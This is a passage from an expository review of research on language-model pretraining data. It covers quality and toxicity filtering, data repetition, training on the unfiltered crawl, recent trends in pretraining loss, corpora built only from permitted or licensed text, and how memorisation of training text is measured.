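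In DataComp-LM, published the same month, Li, Fang and colleagues gave participants the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl and the same training software, so that only the choice of text could vary. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on their own selection, DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Adding Wikipedia, books and other traditional sources improved the weaker web corpora they tested but made DCLM-Baseline slightly worse. At least on these tests, a well-filtered crawl no longer had to be supplemented with Wikipedia, which OpenAI had repeated three times in GPT-3's training in 2020.

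In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs published between 2019 and 2025 with public corpora from the same years and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations (single additions or multiplications). They then estimated how much more computing the older methods would need to match the newer ones' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Changes in data were equivalent to 12.0 times the computing, and changes in model design to 3.7 times.

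The gain probably had little to do with more text. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. If the models read 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio commonly drawn from the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, then 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. The 2019 corpus, a copy of GPT-2's Reddit-based collection, already had about 9 billion tokens, so at this size the gain must have come almost entirely from which pages the model read. Patel and Han doubt that the gain carries over to large models, which have the capacity to absorb a lot of mediocre text. They add that many advances in model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that researchers can't observe in small runs.

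Another reason to discount part of the gain is that developers choose filters by their scores on multiple-choice tests, and Patel and Han measured progress mostly with tests of the same kind. In *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025), Saada, Béthune and colleagues examined classifiers that, like DCLM-Baseline's, keep the web pages most similar to a set of good text. Models trained on the selected pages did better on tests, but they did not necessarily get better at predicting the good text itself, which they would be expected to do if the filter really found more text of that kind.

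According to the researchers, this happens because the classifier ranks the good text too. Good documents that look very unlike web pages get high scores, while those that look ordinary get low ones. The filter therefore selects pages that resemble only part of the good set, and the model gets little training text that resembles the rest. This fairly directly demonstrates what Gao guessed in 2021, that a filter scores only a proxy for good text.

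### Toxic text

Most developers would rather leave abusive text out, whatever its effect on test scores. Longpre and colleagues measured that effect by filtering C4 with a Google classifier that rates insults, threats and obscenity. When they removed the most toxic 39% of the data, the model wrote less abuse, but its scores on ordinary questions fell by 2.7%. It also became worse at recognising abuse, which is a drawback for comment moderation. Models recognised abuse best when the filter removed the least toxic pages instead.

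Filtering for quality made models write more toxic text. Books are again part of the reason, because they scored well for quality but had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile. Quality and toxicity filters work against each other, so a developer can't rely on a single score for both.

A 2025 experiment suggests that including some toxic text in training can make a model's toxicity easier to reduce afterward. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues mixed C4 with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and trained models of about a billion parameters on the mixtures. As expected, models trained on more 4chan text initially wrote more toxic text. The researchers then used a technique that finds the direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the model away from it as it generates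 text. This worked better on the models trained on some toxic text, which ended up less toxic for the same loss of general ability.

This is probably because a model that has seen a lot of abusive text represents abuse separately from other features, while a model that has rarely seen it represents it mixed with them. The result is evidence against the assumption that a flaw in the corpus must become a flaw in the finished model. But the models were small, and anyone who downloads the weights can skip the correction, so it would be rash to conclude that developers should add abusive text to their corpora.

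### Running out of good text

A strict filter leaves less text, and a developer with a large computing budget must then either repeat it or relax the filter. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues studied repetition in 2023, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, with about 400 training runs on models of up to 9 billion parameters. They estimated that k passes over a corpus are worth about

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(k−1)/15.4))

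passes over fresh text.

| Passes over the same text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Repeating training data for up to about four passes does almost no harm. After 40 passes, further training has almost no benefit. GPT-3 was trained on three passes over Wikipedia, which is within the four-pass limit.

The formula also shows why a filter that helps on a small training budget may not help on a large one. Suppose a filter keeps one page in ten. A developer with enough compute to train on the whole corpus once could instead train on the selected tenth ten times, which is worth 78% of a fresh corpus. The filter is then better if the selected text is at least 1.3 times as useful per token, which is an easy standard to meet. With ten times the budget, the developer could make ten passes over the whole corpus, worth 7.8 fresh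 corpora, or 100 passes over the selected tenth, worth only 1.6. The selected text must now be 4.8 times as useful. This calculation is rough because it ignores model size, but the required advantage clearly grows with the budget.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that, if they adjusted the training settings for repetition, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus could beat one pass over the original corpus, which was ten times larger. They got better results still by repeating some documents more than others. They concluded that filtering would remain worthwhile as models grew.

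The earliest evidence on scale comes from models trained on images and their captions. In the 2024 paper *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues found that good examples lost value as the model saw them again, so the best strictness of filtering depended on how long training would last. The loosest filters did best with large compute budgets. The researchers argued that a filter can't be judged good without specifying a compute budget. Most published comparisons of text filters use a single budget, usually a small one, so they provide little evidence about how the filters would perform with larger models.

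### Training on the unfiltered crawl

In May 2026 Mohri and colleagues extended this idea by asking whether, with enough computing, it might be best not to filter at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl that DataComp-LM had used. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, each for many different lengths of time, and looked for the lowest loss that training on each kind of text could produce, however much computing that took.

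The researchers applied the filters within each sample, so each filtered corpus was a subset of the unfiltered one. In the smallest sample, a RefinedWeb-style pipeline left about 87 million tokens and DCLM-Baseline left about 14 million. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of textbook-like passages written by a model, none of which the models had trained on. All three are clean English, which should have favoured the models trained on filtered data.

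Filtering clearly helped the smallest model. Even after 100 billion tokens of training, the version trained on unfiltered text still did worse than the versions trained on text from the looser filters. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on unfiltered text did worse at first but eventually outperformed those trained on text from any of the five filters. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, although the filter classified 72% of that text as non-English.

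The researchers increased DCLM-Baseline from 14 million tokens to 100 million, more than the RefinedWeb-style subset had. The unfiltered sample still did better, so having too few tokens was not the only reason DCLM-Baseline lost.

Winning took longer as the sample grew. For the billion-parameter model against the RefinedWeb-style filter:

| Sample size | Passes before unfiltered text wins | Tokens read |
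|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | about 100 billion |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the amount of training needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew about 150-fold. A larger model needed fewer passes over the sample, and a smaller one might never reach that point. At 80 million parameters, a model trained on unfiltered text did better on the smallest sample but not on the largest. The advantage of unfiltered text therefore depends on model size and training time together, and a developer who increases only one may see no benefit.

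#### Deliberate junk

Mohri and colleagues added junk to the smallest sample to see how bad text could get before it harmed training. Some of the junk was invented words, each a random string of three to eight letters, and the rest was real web pages with their words in random order. They added as much as eight times more shuffled text than ordinary text, at which point only about a tenth of the documents were readable.

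Invented words and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. Larger models learned to cope with the invented words, and a small amount even helped slightly, for reasons that aren't clear. At 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the most extreme gave better results than the original sample after about 11 billion tokens of training, and the researchers expected the most extreme one to do so eventually. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected if they often appear on the same page.

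The model did get worse at predicting the first word of a document, where no earlier text indicates whether the page is normal or shuffled. After a few words, it can distinguish the two. The researchers propose that a large enough model handles junk separately from real text, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear model, in which unrelated tasks interfere with each other until the model has enough capacity for all of them.

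Subramanyam and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from damaged documents, but they used one small model and a single pass over the text. Under those conditions, Mohri and colleagues found no benefit from junk either.

#### When a filter should still help

False text is another matter. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will presumably learn it. Mohri and colleagues give a simple formula for when a filter helps in such cases. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, r the share of right text that the filter keeps, and w the share of wrong text that it keeps. The improvement in loss is

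−log(p + (1 − p) × w/r).

If half the relevant text is wrong and a filter removes half of the wrong text and none of the right text, the improvement is 0.29. If only a tenth of the text is wrong, the same filter yields an improvement of 0.05. A filter that keeps wrong text more often than right text does harm. Filters are therefore useful when errors are common and the filter can detect them, but none of the common filters checks facts.

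To look for errors in the crawl, the researchers then searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in every subject. Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones. But the researchers chose subjects with rare, distinctive words, and perhaps few people spread falsehoods about subjects like college biology, so the ratio could be worse for health advice or politics.

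#### How far away the crossover is

The researchers extended their trend to all 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 tokens of training per parameter and once assuming four passes over the text. Under both assumptions, the whole crawl would beat the RefinedWeb-style filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs they cite, which used about 5 × 10²⁶, and ten times as many as the 10²⁹ in a forecast they cite for 2030.

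Four passes over 240 trillion tokens is 960 trillion tokens. Using the same rule as before, 10³⁰ operations would be enough to train a model of about 170 trillion parameters on that many tokens. The estimate also extrapolates a trend from a 10-billion-token sample to a pool 24,000 times as large. The two methods agree well, but both rely on the same small experiments, so their agreement doesn't make the extrapolation much more reliable.

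Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They tested models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A design that splits a model into many specialised parts might be more sensitive to bad text. A small random sample contains far fewer duplicates than the full crawl, so the experiment could show little about the effect of duplication, the fault that mattered most in RefinedWeb. The crawls all date from before 2023 and contain little AI-generated text. The researchers say filtering should still matter when computing is scarce, and they estimate that it will be scarce for years.

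Adding unselected text has therefore improved models only under fairly narrow conditions. The model had to be large for the amount of text, the training had to be long, and the extra text had to be irrelevant or garbled rather than false. At the budgets developers have had, selecting the text has usually worked better. Experiments support both the call for more data and the call for better data, but at different budgets.

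### The fall in loss since early 2026

Commercial developers rarely publish the numbers needed to test this on their own models. OpenAI made a partial exception on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist released loss figures for the company's base models (models that have only been pretrained) in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that AI developers use loss as a common measure.

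Two days later, the independent evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out computer code from OpenAI. Until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly fall in perplexity went from about 2% to about 14%.

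The scaling formula suggests that if developers increase their models and training text by the same proportion each year, loss should fall more and more slowly, because each increase removes the same fraction of the reducible loss that remains. A sharp acceleration means that something else changed, such as the rate of spending, the training methods or the text.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the slow years the anomaly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) likewise notes that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes most of the progress in that period to later stages of training. He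 also reports doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss, and because the set of test code is small. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that loss also falls over time on Anthropic's curve. The general decline is therefore less likely to be a quirk of OpenAI's test, but this result does not establish what caused the acceleration.

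None of these writers attributes the acceleration to better or more plentiful text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) expects that some future gains may come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include. He would like to see the same chart plotted against compute instead of dates. That would show whether OpenAI was getting more out of each operation or using more operations. Isolating the effect of the text would also require knowing what each model was trained on.

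## Models trained only on permitted text

Researchers who tested filters sorted text by how well it trained a model, whether or not anyone had permission to use it. Since 2024, several teams have measured how much performance a model loses when it is trained only on permitted text. They compare it with a model trained on both permitted and unpermitted text.

The result depends heavily on what the researchers count as permission. Some teams take only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed by its owner. Others treat the lack of an objection as permission and take any web page unless the site's owner has opted out of AI crawling. A Norwegian project negotiated with rights holders for access to their books and newspapers.

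### Which licences count

Most openly licensed corpora follow the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation under which anyone may use, change and share a work for any purpose. This rules out licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. It allows CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit, and CC BY-SA, the licence Wikipedia uses, which adds a "share-alike" condition that anyone who adapts the work must release the result on the same terms.

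*The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes the most cautious of the large corpora, with 132 million documents from 16 sources. Its makers screened for breach of contract as well as copyright infringement, since a website's terms of use can forbid training. They also rejected share-alike text, perhaps because a court might treat a model trained on it as an adaptation of it. That rule excludes Wikipedia, and nearly all the remaining text comes from government documents.

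*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) includes share-alike text and covers many more languages. Most of its two trillion tokens are in the public domain, meaning that no copyright applies. For scientific papers, the team relied on the licences listed in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. For old books that came without a library's guarantee, they worked out the copyright status themselves from details such as the author's dates.

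*The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that started from the German part of Common Corpus. Stricter rules on licensing and quality cut that part from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion, and new sources brought the total to 155 billion. Nearly half of the corpus is news, mostly from historical newspapers. The team relied on the licences stated by libraries, universities and government agencies without auditing them, and acknowledges that some may be wrong.

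In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accepted the same licences as Gienapp's team, but only from sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence.

| Corpus | Size | Share-alike text | Basis for accepting a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 132 million documents | Rejected | Screening for copyright and contract terms |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion tokens | Accepted | Catalogue and library records, with some checks of its own |
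| German Commons | 155 billion tokens | Accepted | Licences stated by established institutions |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes | Accepted | Sources where the owner supplied the licence, with manual checks |

These differences affect which texts each corpus includes. Kandpal and colleagues excluded YouTube-Commons, a collection of YouTube transcripts. They also excluded OpenAlex because its licence details are often wrong. The German Commons includes text from both, and YouTube-Commons supplies 9% of its tokens.

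### False licences

The Common Pile, released in June 2025, draws on 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, parliamentary debates, old books, textbooks, wikis and computer code. The hardest part of building it was handling what its makers call licence laundering, in which someone reposts a work they do not own under an open licence. For example, a YouTube user might upload part of a television programme and mark it as CC BY without having the right to license it. Software that checks only the licence label cannot distinguish this upload from a validly licensed one.

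Kandpal and colleagues therefore did much of the checking by hand. They picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that post their own work and transcribed 1.1 million videos from them. They downloaded about 330,000 wikis and removed those that seemed to contain a lot of laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for a Creative Commons notice. Such a notice may cover only a photograph on the page, so they inspected the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept 537.

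Software also misses genuine licences. Many sites show the licence as an image, which a text search can't read, and some publish contradictory notices such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". The team found no reliable way to automate licence checks.

An open licence on a dataset does not always mean that the text in it is openly licensed. FineWeb's open licence covers only the collection, and the people who wrote the web pages keep their rights in the text.

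After cleaning, the openly licensed web pages came to 58 gigabytes, or about 14.5 billion tokens at the team's ratio of about four bytes per token. FineWeb has roughly a thousand times as many tokens, though it drew on fewer than twice as many snapshots. Checking more domains would have narrowed the gap, but few people who publish on the web attach a licence that allows any use.

Some errors surely remain. A public-domain government report may quote a copyrighted book, and an owner may have changed a licence since the team collected the text in late 2024.

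### The controlled test

The raw Common Pile was 63% computer code and 13% patents. Cleaning cut the corpus from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mostly by discarding code, and left patents as the largest source. The team trained small models on individual sources and found that a source's size did not reliably indicate its quality. It therefore used only a quarter of the patents and planned six passes over most of the better sources. In the resulting mixture, 27% of the tokens come from one collection of research papers and 13% from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

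Kandpal and colleagues compared this mixture with other corpora by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. They tested the models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including the exam-style MMLU and ARC. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and in PIQA it chooses how to do a practical task.

| Training text | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of all seven, calculated |
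|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 42.4 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 39.4 |
| Common Pile mixture | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 39.2 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 38.0 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 34.2 |

The averages printed in the paper are 1.3 to 2.0 points higher. They probably include an eighth test, Winogrande, since adding a test with scores near 50 would produce that difference. The researchers said they had dropped Winogrande because its questions were in their corpus. The ranking is the same with or without it.

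FineWeb came first on five of the seven tests. The paper reports that the Common Pile mixture did best on MMLU and ARC, but the two tied on ARC, and the mixture led by only 0.4 points on MMLU. Both MMLU scores are only a few points above guessing, so neither model had learned much of what MMLU tests. FineWeb's 8.3-point lead on HellaSwag is more convincing. Scores on that test depend heavily on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sport, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

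On these tests, the permitted mixture easily beat the earlier permitted corpora, although the comparison is a little unfair to Common Corpus, much of which is not in English. It also beat the Pile, which contained pirated books. But despite the careful selection of its texts, it only matched OSCAR, a web crawl that had barely been cleaned.

### Comma against Llama

The same team then trained two larger models, both called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The team used eleven tests to compare them with models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. It also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to show what a model with a much larger budget could do.

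| | Comma | Llama 1 | Comma | Llama 2 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| Average without coding, calculated | 58.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 | 94.5 |

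Comma beat Llama 1 and Llama 2 on average, but only because of the two coding tests. Without those tests, Llama 1 leads Comma by 1.0 points and Llama 2 leads it by 1.5. Programmers have released code under open licences for decades, so developers who use only permitted text still have plenty of it. Openly licensed everyday writing is scarcer, and more training does not make up for the shortage. On HellaSwag, Llama 1 scored within a point of Qwen3 after training on a thirty-sixth as much text, while doubling Comma's training added only 1.8 points.

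Comma was also compared with outdated models. The matched models date from 2023 and 2024, and most of their developers chose text less skilfully than developers do now. A fairer comparison is with the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline, which scored 64% on MMLU with a somewhat larger training budget, while the second Comma scored 49.8%. Comma therefore shows that permitted text can match the unpermitted text of a few years ago, which is still more than many developers thought possible.

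The second Comma was probably not the best model that could be trained on this text. The team ran the first model's mixture twice. Each run made six passes over some small sources in the main stage of training and two in the final stage, so the second model was trained on them 16 times. By the formula for repetition given earlier, 16 passes are worth about 10.6 passes over fresh text. Kandpal and colleagues expect a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens to do better.

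### What it costs to respect an opt-out

Site owners can refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt, and many have done so since 2023. Common Crawl obeys the file as it stands on the day of the crawl, so older snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since refused. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what developers would lose by respecting the newer refusals. Removing every site that blocked any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025 cut 8% of the tokens from FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb. Many of the sites that lost the most pages cover news, science or health.

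The "data compliance gap" is the difference in test scores between a model trained on the full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on the reduced corpus. For models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the average score over ten tests was 42.5% with the full corpus and 42.8% with the reduced one. The reduced corpus's small advantage comes entirely from Winogrande, on which both models were close to guessing. Without that test, the full corpus leads by 0.3 points. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU. A gap this small is hard to distinguish from chance, and tests of models this weak might not reveal a larger gap.

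Fan and colleagues then removed another 1,158 news publishers from the training data, whether or not they had opted out. Scores hardly changed, either on average or on questions about politics and recent facts, where news ought to help most.

Removing a publisher's site from a training corpus doesn't remove copies of its articles on other sites. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with pages from the *New York Times* site. In the reduced corpus, 0.267% still did, about three-quarters of the original share. When the researchers read the matches, they found that many were republished articles. Developers therefore give up little by complying with opt-outs, but a newspaper that opts out gains much less control over its work than it might expect.

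The researchers did find that models trained only on permitted text scored lower on tests of facts from tables and lists, on tests with false statements designed to fool a model, and on medical questions. For the medical comparison, they took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a 500-question test based on biomedical papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, or eight more right answers. The score on a second set of questions, on science and public health, rose more, from 44.5% to 46.9%, but adding unrelated mathematics and science pages also raised it by 1.1 points. It is plausible that excluding these sites weakens a model's medical knowledge, since a few publishers hold much of the specialist writing, but the evidence is thin.

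### Apertus

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to much larger models in *Apertus*. Apertus is a Swiss public project run mainly by two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre. Its two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

The team listed the million English domains and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text to FineWeb and its multilingual successor. It downloaded each site's robots.txt in January 2025 and deleted all text from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including text crawled as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. If a site had no robots.txt or had gone offline, the team treated its pages as usable. The team did not check sites that contributed too little text to make the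 lists, so blocking AI crawlers did not remove their text.

| Model | General language tests, average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

Apertus did well on general language tests, several of which cover many languages, and worse on factual knowledge. On MMLU, the smaller model scored 1.8 points below Llama and the larger one 10.7 points below. The opt-outs are probably not the main cause. Under the scaling formula from the previous section, removing 8% of 15 trillion tokens raises the loss by only about 0.002, although that calculation treats all text as equally useful and so could miss the value of particular sites. Apertus also devoted about 40% of its training text to languages other than English and used a training method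 designed to limit memorisation, which may also have lowered its scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model without the opt-outs, so nobody can separate these effects.

### Adding Norwegian books and newspapers

Most of these teams removed text that other developers use, but a project in Norway started with text that anyone could obtain and added protected works with the rights holders' agreement. Publishers' organisations had complained to the government in late 2023 about the use of their material, and the culture ministry asked the National Library for evidence on which to base a compensation scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's results.

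The base corpus had 40 billion words of web pages, public documents, code and out-of-copyright works, mostly in Norwegian. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including almost 500,000 copyrighted books and tens of millions of newspaper articles. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each for the same number of steps and tested both on 28 Norwegian tasks. The model trained on the extended corpus scored 6.73% higher on average.

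Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so training went through the first model's corpus about three times and the second's about twice. Repetition at that level does little harm, so most of the gain must come from the content of the added text. But the extended corpus also had more foreign-language web text, which the team added to keep the language proportions steady, so not all of the gain is due to protected works.

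To see which works helped, the team trained the finished base model for 10,000 more steps on one kind of protected text at a time.

| Text added | Words (billion) | Change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

These figures are less reliable than the main result because the extra steps amount to about 16% more training, and the team lists no base model that had the same extra training on ordinary text. Some of the gain from newspapers could come from training for longer. For the same reason, fiction may have done more harm than the table shows.

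Fiction may still be useful to developers, since the model trained on it wrote more varied text than the others and none of the 28 tasks tested storytelling. De la Rosa and colleagues say that fiction needs better tests. The result for newspapers is the opposite of what Fan's team found in English, perhaps because an article missing from a Norwegian corpus is less likely than an English one to appear on another site.

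The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mostly on English, instead of from random weights. Mistral 7B may already have been trained on so much text that more of any kind added little. Its training data may also have included similar protected works, but the company has not disclosed that data, so the researchers could not check.

The team had planned to release the base models, since existing agreements covered all the text used to train them. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of those agreements, so the team had to withhold the models. It then removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the training data, trained replacements that performed about as well, and released those.

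### Whether an open licence is consent

Someone who published a tutorial under CC BY in 2010 agreed that anyone could use it for any purpose, though they almost certainly did not have language models in mind. Kandpal and colleagues concede this, and point out that most open licences cover media and formats "now known or hereafter devised". That is a good legal answer, but permission for all future uses is broader and vaguer than consent to language model training.

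Stack Exchange posts are permitted as training text if judged by their licence but forbidden if judged by the site's opt-out, and the users who wrote them chose neither policy. The posts are under CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy them. However, Fan and colleagues used the site as one of their three examples of text to check for after filtering, which suggests that its robots.txt blocked AI crawlers. In July 2024 the company also stopped uploading copies of its sites to the Internet Archive and offered downloads only to logged-in users. The Common Pile team used copies that volunteers had uploaded that December.

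Another difficulty is that CC BY licences require attribution. Distributors of a corpus can easily provide it, but no one can yet do so reliably for a model's answers, because tracing an answer to the training documents that influenced it is still a research problem.

Even so, an open licence is much better evidence of permission than silence, because the owner chose it deliberately and its terms were public. The objection mostly does not apply to works in the public domain, since their authors are long dead, like Austen, or were government employees writing for the public. Apertus has weaker evidence of permission, since its developers count as willing millions of site owners who have never heard of robots.txt.

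### Whether the results hold for larger models

Kandpal's controlled test used models with 1.7 billion parameters, and Fan's used models with 1.5 billion. Small models can store little beyond common knowledge, so removing a rare source may not hurt their performance. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap would grow with model size. Their medical result gives some reason to think it would, because including the medical sites made almost no difference after 100 billion tokens of training but a visible difference after 1.7 trillion.

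The supply of text is a more definite obstacle. At the team's ratio, the cleaned Common Pile holds about 460 billion tokens, more than a third of them from patents. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, equivalent to 78 passes over the whole corpus. Under the repetition formula, repeating the corpus any number of times is equivalent to training on at most 16.4 times as much text without repetition, or about 7.5 trillion tokens. The limit is approximate because a developer could keep more of the code, but a developer using only this corpus could not match current practice by training for longer.

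The amount of open text is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages from FineWeb's thousand largest domains overlapped with Common Corpus, partly because many open documents are PDF files that web pipelines skip. A developer could combine the Common Pile, which is mostly English, with the multilingual Common Corpus, although duplicates would reduce the total.

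Some researchers in 2026 have turned to old text, where permission is seldom a problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, with a record of each document's origin and a review of the rights in each source. Its largest model has only 349 million parameters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text ends in 1913, and compares it with Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion. Books published that long ago are out of copyright in the United States, though a scanned edition may include newer notes. These models are useful for studying the past, but Longpre and colleagues' tests with older crawls suggest that their age is a severe disadvantage for present-day use.

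Other developers apply a licence rule only to the last stage of training. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes one such model, which assesses medical evidence. Its author excluded even share-alike articles, and kept private a second version trained on articles with stricter terms because it is legally unsettled whether anyone may openly release such a model. But both versions began as Qwen3-4B-Base, and Alibaba has not released the text it used to train that model.

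## Tests of how much training text models retain

A model trained on text without permission may also be able to reproduce some of it. Most passages change the model's weights only slightly and leave nothing recognisable, but the model can repeat some word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation is partly a data quality problem, because duplicates are a fault in a corpus and models memorise repeated passages far more often than passages that occur once. It also raises the question of consent, because a model can include a memorised passage in an answer without the author's permission.

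### How researchers measure it

Extraction means getting a model to output a passage from its training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation more broadly, to include anything that someone could reconstruct by examining the model in any way. Extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a model may also have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract.

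In the usual test, researchers give the model the beginning of a passage from its training corpus and check whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 50 tokens is about 25 words in the corpus used. That is longer than a typical English sentence, so a match is rarely due to chance.

An exact match gives only a yes or a no, while chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a model will continue a passage correctly, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the result is

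0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about one success in 200 attempts. They count a passage as extracted if the probability is at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000, which requires an average of about 87% per token. That may sound lenient, so they also tested models on books published after training had ended. In one novel from 2025, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

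### Model size, repetition and context

Early evidence came from a 2021 study of GPT-2, in which Carlini and several co-authors found about 600 passages from the model's 40-gigabyte training corpus in its output. Some contained private details such as working phone numbers. The researchers checked the matches by hand, so 600 was a minimum.

In the more systematic 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues tested EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile and ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They found that the largest had memorised at least 1% of the corpus. They then drew a second sample that over-represented long and frequently repeated passages, to see what makes memorisation more likely.

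- **Size:** A model ten times as large completed another 19 percentage points of the passages. On that trend, doubling the size adds about 6 points.
- **Repetition:** Models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, but they completed many of those that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Context:** The largest model completed 33% of the passages when it received 50 tokens of the preceding text, and 65% when it received 450.

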